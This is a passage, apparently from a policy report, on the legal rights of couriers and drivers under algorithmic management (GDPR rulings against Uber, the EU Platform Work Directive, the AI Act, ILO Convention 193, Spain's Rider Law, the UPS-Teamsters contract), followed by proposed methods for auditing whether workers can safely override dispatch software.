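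The court also counted assigning rides, calculating fares and rating drivers as significant automated decisions, along with deactivation. This helps couriers who lose offers but keep their accounts. A single instruction to turn left would be much harder to bring under Article 22, even if it sent the driver towards a flood.

After the drivers won, Uber did not fully comply with the court's order, and later in 2023 a Dutch court told it to pay €584,000 in penalties. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber could automatically suspend the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*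 (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fine is the second largest under European privacy law.

Uber is appealing the fine. The fine is large enough to give every platform a strong reason to have people review deactivations, but it came four years after the period it covers and doesn't show whether Uber's reviews have improved since.

### The AI Act, the ILO convention and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal characteristics. Developers must design these systems so that people can disregard, override or stop them, and employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As under the Platform Work Directive, the company chooses who oversees the system. Employers must tell workers and their representatives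 before using such a system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they may not cover some dispatch software. If Wolt's system considers only a courier's location and vehicle, as the company says, it may not be allocating work by behaviour or personal characteristics. A simple program with fixed rules may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

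The International Labour Organization's Convention 193, adopted on 12 June 2026, applies to platform workers whether or not they are employees. *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement by the ITF, the international federation of transport unions, lists its main protections. Workers get a written explanation of automated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work, and a review with human involvement if the platform suspends or deactivates them. They may also remove themselves from dangerous situations, so the convention extends the right to refuse dangerous work to the self-employed.

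The ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and Wang reports that none had done so by early November. The federation, which campaigned for the convention for more than eight years, is therefore premature in declaring that the rules have now changed for millions of transport workers. Governments that ratify it will still have to decide what "human involvement" means, and the Amsterdam judgment on Uber would be a good place to start.

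The planned EU Quality Jobs Act could bring similar rules to workplaces that are not platforms, such as parcel depots and trucking companies. The European Commission had not yet proposed the act on 30 November 2026, when Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the responsible commissioner hoped to do so in early December. They want the act to guarantee independent human review and require employers to suspend harmful systems. They argue against relying on the GDPR because a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. A six-minute countdown is an example of such a target.

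| Instrument | Oversight of the system | Review after a decision | The worker's own authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, by people the platform appoints | Yes, with a written answer within two weeks | None of its own, but employees keep their emergency powers under the 1989 safety directive |
| GDPR | Only indirectly, through checks on data use | Human intervention in significant decisions that software makes alone | None |
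| AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | An explanation of some decisions, but no general right to review | None |
| ILO Convention 193, once ratified | Platforms must explain how their systems affect work | Yes, for suspension and deactivation | A right to leave dangerous situations |

### Whether human oversight makes things worse

The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that human oversight protects people, even when the law requires it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They accept the software's mistakes or override its correct recommendations. Green argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who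 signs off each decision, without defending the algorithm itself.

The same could happen on a delivery platform. Suppose unrealistic deadlines lead to 1,000 unfair penalties a month, and couriers appeal 50 of them. Even if a reviewer cancels all 50, the other 950 remain in place. The platform can truthfully say that it offers human review and overturned every unfair penalty that couriers appealed, without changing the deadlines.

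People do sometimes catch errors, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did. But those staff had heard the call, which gave them information the software lacked. A reviewer in an office has no such advantage unless the courier's account reaches them. This is a reason to design reviews around the facts the software lacks, and Green's evidence should worry any company whose reviewers have only the information the algorithm used.

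A better reply is that review can lead to changes in the system. Under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, a platform that has infringed someone's rights must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future. If this duty were enforced, the platform would have to respond to the 50 successful appeals by examining the deadlines and the other 950 penalties. Green's own remedy goes further by requiring agencies to justify an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The directive requires evaluation, but the platform carries it out, and only workers' representatives are sure to receive the results without asking.

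The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the person in the loop takes the blame when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash, except that the person protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver. One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, which its automation had given them little practice in doing. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

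A later example is the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a duty to watch the road, so some of the blame was fair. It is harder to accept that one person should carry nearly all of it when Uber designed the system and chose to rely on a single bored human as the backup.

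Elish's argument points to a serious risk in giving couriers an override button. If a courier follows the app onto a flooded road and is hurt, the company can say the courier should have pressed the button. The risk is greater if the button is hard to reach or if the courier has learned that using it costs money.

But workers would still be blamed if the override button were removed. Passengers already blame Shucle's drivers in South Korea for detours the software chose, and Amazon's cameras have recorded events against drivers when another car cut in. Workers without authority can be blamed for bad results they had no means to prevent. It makes more sense to match responsibility to the information, time and authority a person had. For couriers, that means they should be permitted, but not required, to override an instruction. A company should be able to question a courier who recklessly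 departs from an instruction, but it should not discipline anyone merely for following one.

### What consultation can achieve

Workers have more influence if they can help decide how a system works before it goes live. Article 13 of the directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated systems. The representatives may bring an expert, and the platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The company still makes the final decision after consultation, so Aloisi and De Stefano call for collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems. Workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

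An OECD experiment in three German firms suggests that consulting workers preserves the software's productivity gains and improves the quality of jobs, according to Aloisi and De Stefano's summary. Companies sometimes fear that consultation will instead take away the efficiency they bought the software for.

This is encouraging, but three firms is a very small sample, and all three were in Germany, where elected works councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German managers and workers are used to negotiating over such technology. Couriers who never meet their managers, and may have no elected representatives, would find it much harder to negotiate.

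### What Spain's Rider Law changed

Spain tried both employment status and algorithmic transparency before the rest of the EU. Its Rider Law, passed in May 2021, presumes that platform couriers are employees and gives workers' representatives access to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions. In *An incomplete double movement*, Vieira (2025) followed the results from July 2022 to January 2024. The study drew on interviews with 21 couriers, six dispatchers, seven union leaders and two labour inspectors, and on 66 hours of observation in three cities.

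The presumption of employment changed couriers' working conditions a good deal. The couriers Vieira interviewed, who worked for Just Eat or for contractors of Uber Eats, had open-ended contracts, fixed wages and paid leave. They generally felt more secure than they would have as freelancers. But by the end of 2022 Uber Eats had partly gone back to self-employed couriers, because a competitor was ignoring the law. Several of its contractors laid off their staff, and some couriers who stayed had to accept shorter hours.

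Couriers gained little freedom on the road. Uber Eats' contractors expected them to average at least two deliveries an hour over a month and to reject no jobs unless something like a closed restaurant made delivery impossible. Some also gave couriers seven minutes to hand over the food once they were near the customer. Couriers who missed a target could get a formal warning, or "strike". One strike usually meant a deduction from wages, and several could mean dismissal. Some companies issued strikes automatically, and the timer was not adjusted for buildings without a lift or customers who did not answer the door.

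The period over which a company measures performance matters a lot to a courier who stops to help someone. At two deliveries an hour, a 12-minute stop takes less time than half a delivery and barely changes a monthly average. But if the injured man is lying outside the customer's building, the same stop breaks the seven-minute limit at once.

Just Eat looked at average delivery times, and Vieira found no case in which it had dismissed a courier for accumulated strikes. Yet couriers believed they missed out on extra hours and longer contracts when their times were slow. One said he rode slowly in the rain because he was afraid, and that if the rain went on long enough the company would treat him as a cheat. As employees, these couriers had human managers as well as an algorithm, and dispatchers watching the map sometimes rang to ask why a courier had taken a particular street.

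The right to information about algorithms had no visible effect. By January 2024 none of the unions in the study had used it at Uber Eats. Just Eat had gone beyond the law in December 2021 by agreeing to a joint commission with two unions to audit its algorithms, but two years later the commission did not exist. The unions had not pressed for it because, they said, they lacked the technical knowledge and had more urgent problems, such as equipment and incorrect payslips. An inspector said of complaints about algorithms, "we are simply not prepared. I wouldn't know what to do."

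A more specific rule worked better. Spain also banned outdoor work in dangerous heat unless employers provide adequate protection, and Vieira's couriers said the ban had protected them, though they had no equivalent for rain. Anyone can check the temperature with a thermometer, but a right to inspect an algorithm helps only people who know what to look for. Even a clear rule needs enforcement, as the inspectorate's case against Glovo over the Barcelona heat alert shows.

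Vieira recruited some interviewees through personal contacts, so they may not be typical, and both companies had chosen to obey the law. The study also had no comparison group. But it is strong evidence that a formal right can go unused for years. The expert whom platforms must fund under the EU directive would address the unions' lack of technical knowledge, but would not give overstretched union officials more time or train the inspectors.

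Subcontracting can also make it harder for unions to negotiate over algorithms. Uber Eats referred Spanish unions to the companies that employed its couriers, and by January 2024 the unions had not reached an agreement with any of them. The contractors could not explain how work was assigned, because Uber's algorithm assigned it. Under Article 3 of the directive, people who work through an intermediary must have the same protection as those the platform engages directly. For food delivery, Bronowicka and Kocher favour the simpler solution of banning subcontracting, so that the company that controls the algorithm is also the employer.

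Courts can sometimes rule against a scoring system under existing law. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers who missed shifts. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that the system cut couriers' access to later shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. The court held Deliveroo responsible for ignoring the reasons for absences. A courier marked down for helping an injured man could make a similar argument, though helping strangers does not have the legal protection that strikes do.

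### The UPS and Teamsters contract

The strongest protection for a worker's daily choices may be a limit on how managers use data. The 2023 contract between UPS and the Teamsters, for example, bans discipline based solely on technology. Earlier contracts had a narrower rule. Before UPS could dismiss a driver over satellite tracking data, it had to confirm the violation by direct observation or other evidence, unless the driver had set out to defraud the company. The 2023 contract also bars cameras that film drivers inside the cab.

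Suppose a driver leaves the route ORION planned because the road is flooded. The tracking data record a four-mile detour but not the flood. A supervisor who wants to discipline the driver needs more than the data and will normally have to ask what happened, which gives the driver a chance to explain that the road was flooded.

The contract also lets a driver whom UPS wants to suspend or dismiss stay at work on full pay until the grievance procedure has upheld the decision, except for the most serious offences. Most delivery platforms remove the worker first and consider any dispute afterwards. Keeping people at work during a dispute greatly reduces the harm a false accusation does to them.

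The word "solely" weakens the clause, as it does the GDPR. A supervisor might glance at the driver's record, add a sentence and claim to have other evidence. The Amsterdam court refused to count a token human contribution, and grievance panels would have to be equally strict. The clause also covers only discipline. UPS can still plan a day with no time to spare, and a driver who fears a longer shift may stay on the route even without a threat from a supervisor.

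It is hard to tell how much the clause has changed supervisors' behaviour, because the contract shows only what UPS promised, and grievances usually stay between the company and the union. But drivers can use the clause without understanding ORION. They need a union steward and a supervisor whose only evidence is a tracking report, which is much more realistic than what Spanish law required of unions.

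A couriers' union could combine this approach with the directive. Article 25 requires governments to encourage collective bargaining over platform work, including over algorithms. The union could ask for couriers to have the protections that Article 10 gives overseers. Couriers would be allowed to set aside an instruction in an emergency, trained in when to do so, and able to keep their accounts and normal share of offers while the platform investigates. The agreement should name the person who must answer disputes and set a date by which a joint committee must meet, because Just Eat's committee was agreed but never put into practice.

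## Test whether workers can use their discretion

A formal right can go unused for years, as Spanish unions' right to information about algorithms did. If a company or union has secured couriers the right to set aside an instruction, it therefore needs to find out whether they can use it when they have a good reason. A count of overrides, which the app may already log, is almost useless without knowing why couriers override instructions or follow them.

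### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose couriers override 1 per cent of a dispatch system's instructions. They may override so few because the other 99 per cent are right, or because they are afraid of losing work, don't know they are allowed to override, or are too busy to try.

Drivers at the Indian parcel company in *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* are allowed to mark a parcel "not attempted" if they can't get to it. They seldom do, partly because a manager may reprimand them. Some falsely report a failed delivery attempt instead. The "not attempted" entries therefore understate how many parcels drivers didn't attempt to deliver.

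Counting complaints has the same weakness. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they fear the consequences or do not know the procedure.

A high override rate is equally ambiguous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of hospital prescribing software that warns prescribers about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Prescribers overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts, and clinical reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

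In one of the studies, prescribers overrode 77 per cent of drug-allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones, a difference they could find only by examining individual cases. An auditor of a dispatch system has to examine individual cases too, including those where workers followed instructions, because a courier who rides past an injured man as instructed won't appear among the overrides.

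### Four measures

The measures below use the term "justified occasion" for a situation in which a reasonable worker with the same information would have had good reason to depart from the instruction. Two reviewers should separately judge whether each case was a justified occasion, without knowing what the worker did, and the auditor should report how often they agree.

| Measure | Data needed | How a company could game it |
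|---|---|---|
| **Departure share:** the share of justified occasions on which workers departed | Incident reports, messages to support staff, route data and a sample of punctual jobs | It defines "justified" narrowly or discourages reports. |
| **Time to authority:** the time from a worker's first message to a decision by someone who can change the instruction | The times of the message, the answer and the decision | It stops the clock at an automatic reply, or leaves out callers who gave up. |
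| **Refusals upheld:** the share of refusals that the company accepts as justified | Every refusal, with the reason, the outcome and the name of the person who decided | It persuades workers to withdraw difficult cases, or counts refusals it upheld only after closing the account. |
| **Later losses:** the share of workers who lose work or score after departing, compared with similar workers | Offers, pay and scores for several weeks before and after, for both groups | It delays the penalty until the auditor has stopped looking, or switches to one nobody measures, such as worse routes. |

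The auditor should also report how many workers waited longer than the agreed limit for time to authority, because the median can be 30 seconds even if one driver waited 40 minutes beside a flood.

A high share of upheld refusals may be a bad sign. A company that upholds 19 out of 20 refusals has a higher percentage than one that upholds 140 out of 200, but its workers may refuse only when their case is beyond dispute. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends also checking whether a different person re-examines each disputed decision and whether the same problem recurs.

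*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who oversee software must be able to override it without harming their careers, even where the employer measures throughput. Couriers need the same assurance, and the figures on later losses are the most direct test of whether they have it.

Workers can game the measures too, for example by inventing emergencies. At the Indian parcel company, managers ring randomly chosen customers to check drivers' stated reasons, and an algorithm uses drivers' location and call records to flag suspicious reasons. The company keeps the algorithm's rules secret so that drivers can't game them. Auditors can likewise keep secret which records they will sample. But a platform should not use secret rules to penalise couriers, because they could then never be sure that an honest stop wouldn't be penalised.

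### An invented audit

Suppose a platform's incident reports show 120 occasions when a courier had good reason to depart from the AI's instructions, each involving a different courier. Couriers did so on 18 of them, or 15 per cent. Six of those 18 couriers (33 per cent) saw their scores fall within two weeks, compared with 4 per cent of comparable couriers over the same period.

If departing made no difference, each of the 18 couriers would have had a 4 per cent chance of losing score, and the expected number losing score would have been 18 × 0.04 = 0.72. The probability that exactly k of them lose score is C(18, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96¹⁸⁻ᵏ, where C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k couriers from 18. Adding up the probabilities for six or more gives about 0.00005, so six or more couriers would lose score by chance in about one in 20,000 audits.

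This suggests retaliation but does not prove it. The calculation assumes that the couriers' scores moved independently, but all six may have worked through the same storm, when everyone was late. Couriers who departed may also have differed from the others, perhaps because their scores were already falling and they had less to lose. Or the software may have counted the late delivery automatically, without anyone intending to punish the courier. The one-in-20,000 figure is the chance of such a result if departing made no difference, not the chance that the platform did not retaliate.

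The auditor can test some of these explanations using the other 102 couriers, who also had good reason to depart but followed the instruction. If about four of them lost score, the conditions that day are probably not to blame. If about 34 did, which would match the share among those who departed, the storm becomes a much better explanation.

The auditor can also recalculate the six scores without the delivery on which the courier departed from the AI's instructions. If a score would not have fallen, the late delivery caused the loss and the platform should change its formula. If it would have fallen anyway, the auditor should look for customer complaints or managers' decisions made soon after the departure. The platform does not need proof of anyone's motive to restore points that a courier lost for a justified stop.

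The 15 per cent could be too high or too low, because it covers only reported incidents. Couriers who stay on the route have little reason to file a report. If another 180 occasions that justified leaving the route went unreported, and couriers left on only two of them, the true share is 20 out of 300, or about 7 per cent. But couriers who leave the route may also keep quiet for fear of a penalty. If the reports instead missed 40 such occasions, and couriers left on all of them, the true share is 58 out of 160, or about 36 per cent.

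An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by identifying incidents from records that do not depend on couriers, such as those of road closures, weather warnings and ambulance calls, and checking what nearby couriers did. If there are enough cases, the auditor should also compare who received help, as in the tests for prejudice against passengers.

### Drills for couriers and dispatchers

Real emergencies are too rare to test every depot, so companies also need to run emergency drills, which give workers practice too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to step in reliably, because automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events when they are most needed.

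*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people supervise an AI agent, offers a useful design. Participants completed two rounds of three programming tasks. Each round had one task with no planted defect, one with an obvious defect and one with a subtle defect, in random order. The researchers separately measured how well participants thought they had checked the agent's work, what they did to check it, and whether they found and dealt with the planted defects.

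A delivery company could test couriers on an ordinary job, one with an obvious hazard, such as a closed bridge, and one with a subtler hazard, such as a customer whose messages suggest she is becoming confused and may be ill. It could then compare the couriers' confidence with what they did. Without the ordinary job, a courier who overrode every instruction would get a perfect result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends training people with cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

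It is safer to start in a simulator or with a message in the app than to put an actor who seems to need help on the kerb, much as Darley and Batson put one in a doorway. A passer-by might call a real ambulance, or a courier might brake suddenly in traffic. The company should agree on a period for the drills with workers' representatives, without giving dates. It should also pay workers for the time and keep individual results from managers.

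A drill should continue after the courier presses the emergency button. The auditor can let the report go through the usual software and staff, then check two weeks later whether the courier's score or offers fell. This check can reveal a penalty that even the managers did not know about, which a drill exempted from scoring would miss. The platform must reverse any loss to the courier.

Dispatchers need drills too. An auditor can phone at 3 am, posing as a driver who has reached a flooded road, and time how long it takes to get a decision from a person with authority. Ambulance services should use a separate simulation, since a fake call on the live line could delay help for a real patient.

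Workers who suspect a drill may be more careful than usual, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. A small number of drills also gives an imprecise estimate. If couriers stop in 40 out of 50 drills, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 67 to 89 per cent.

### Confidential interviews

Drills show what workers do but not why they do it. An interviewer can ask a courier who followed a bad instruction whether they noticed the problem, knew they could override the instruction, had time to do so and expected a penalty. Couriers who did not know they could override the instruction need training, those who feared a penalty need better protection for their accounts, and those who had no time need longer deadlines.

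In focus groups with recent immigrants and refugees in Canada, most participants said they had not spoken up about hazards and injuries, or were unsure what to do when asked to do something unsafe. *Occupational Health and Safety Vulnerability of Recent Immigrants and Refugees* reports that they feared being fired or, if they were agency or casual workers, not being rehired. One participant worried that making trouble at one company would hurt their chances of being hired at another. A promise from the current employer not to retaliate would not remove that fear, so outside interviewers should keep workers' names from every employer. Interviewers should also speak the workers' languages. They should choose people at random because those with bad experiences may be more likely to volunteer, as with the CUNY injury survey.

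Some questions are too embarrassing to ask directly, such as whether a courier has ridden past an injured person in the past year. One solution is to have each courier toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether an individual's "yes" is true or was due to the coin. If 120 out of 200 couriers answer "yes", about 100 did so because of the coin, so about 20 of the other 100 truthfully answered "yes". The coin makes this estimate of 20 per cent imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

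### Staged rollouts

A company with several depots can introduce a protection at a randomly chosen half of them and extend it to the rest six months later. Until then, auditors can compare the two halves under much the same conditions, which a before-and-after comparison does not allow.

The number of depots matters because couriers at the same depot share managers, streets and weather. With four depots, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the protection first. Even if the protection did nothing, there would be a one in six chance that both protected depots did better than both of the others. With 12 depots, there are 924 ways to choose six, so the chance that all six protected depots would do better than all the others falls to one in 924.

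A protection can look harmful if it makes couriers more willing to report. Suppose couriers at unprotected depots report 40 occasions when departing from the AI's instructions was justified, and say they did so on 18 of them (45 per cent). Couriers at protected depots report 120 such occasions and 42 departures (35 per cent). The protected couriers may have departed more often but also admitted more of the times they followed the instructions anyway. Drills avoid this problem because the auditor knows how many emergencies there were.

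Some protections, such as being able to leave immediate danger, should cover every courier without waiting for a trial. Introducing measures in stages makes more sense when their effects are uncertain, as with longer delivery windows or different ways of paying for stops.

A company can also test a design in simulation before workers use it on the road. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes the OECD's experiment on consulting workers in three German firms, in which researchers altered a simulated system to change both productivity and job quality. A parcel depot could similarly test its design in a simulated storm.

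### What existing surveys measure

Auditors can reuse some questions from existing surveys, but none of the main instruments directly measures whether workers can act on a moral reason. Most measure how much algorithmic management people encounter. *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* (Parent-Rocheleau et al., 2024) tested questions for one such survey on 1,332 gig workers. The survey's 20 items cover monitoring, goal setting, scheduling, performance rating and pay. Workers who reported more exposure to these practices also reported less autonomy, and their perceptions reflected the practices actually in place. But two couriers could encounter the same amount of algorithmic management even if only one had a usable emergency pause.

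Managers' answers have a different limitation, because a manager can confirm that a complaints channel exists without knowing whether workers dare to use it. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Among managers whose firms used such tools, 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Nearly 90 per cent said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD calls for research on how well these safeguards work.

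*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, draws on a 2024 survey of workers. In that survey, 19 per cent of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18 per cent said one allocated their tasks and 10 per cent said one set their hours. These employees reported higher demands and more strain, and performance monitoring had the strongest link with poor health and well-being. This is a good reason to examine monitoring first, but the analysis leaves out the self-employed, including many couriers.

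The closest large survey is AIM-WORK, which had 70,316 respondents across all 27 EU countries (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*). Its questions for workers included whether they could take a break when they wished, reach a manager when they needed to, and decide the order, methods and pace of their work. Others covered whether they had to follow automated instructions and whether a low score could automatically cancel their shifts.

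Using these data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that software that directs tasks and sets their pace was most strongly associated with reduced discretion. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), algorithmic direction is most common in transport. The survey is therefore useful for deciding where to audit. But its questions do not distinguish a courier who can only take breaks between orders from one who can also stop for an injured man during an order.

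In another survey, *The consequences of ISO 45001*, a study of workplace safety in Korea, asked respondents to rate the statement "Employees in my workplace can refuse to work if they feel unsafe" from 1 to 5. This covers refusing because of danger to the worker, but not refusing in order to help somebody else. The researchers averaged the answer with two others, including whether employees always follow safety procedures. A workplace that scores 1 for refusal and 5 for the other two items therefore has the same average as one that scores 5 for refusal and 3 for the others. An auditor who uses the refusal item should report it separately.

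*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) comes closer, listing the "capacity to deviate from algorithmic recommendations" as a sign of autonomy, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure this capacity. A questionnaire could do so by asking workers whether they had a good reason to depart from an instruction in the past month, and whether they did. It could then ask those who departed whether they lost pay, score or work, and those who did not what stopped them. The question about having a reason should come first, because otherwise a courier who never needed to depart would look the same as one who did not dare. The answers would still have to be checked against drills and records, since de Boer and Raaphorst's study of Dutch inspectors suggests that software can steer people without making them feel less free.
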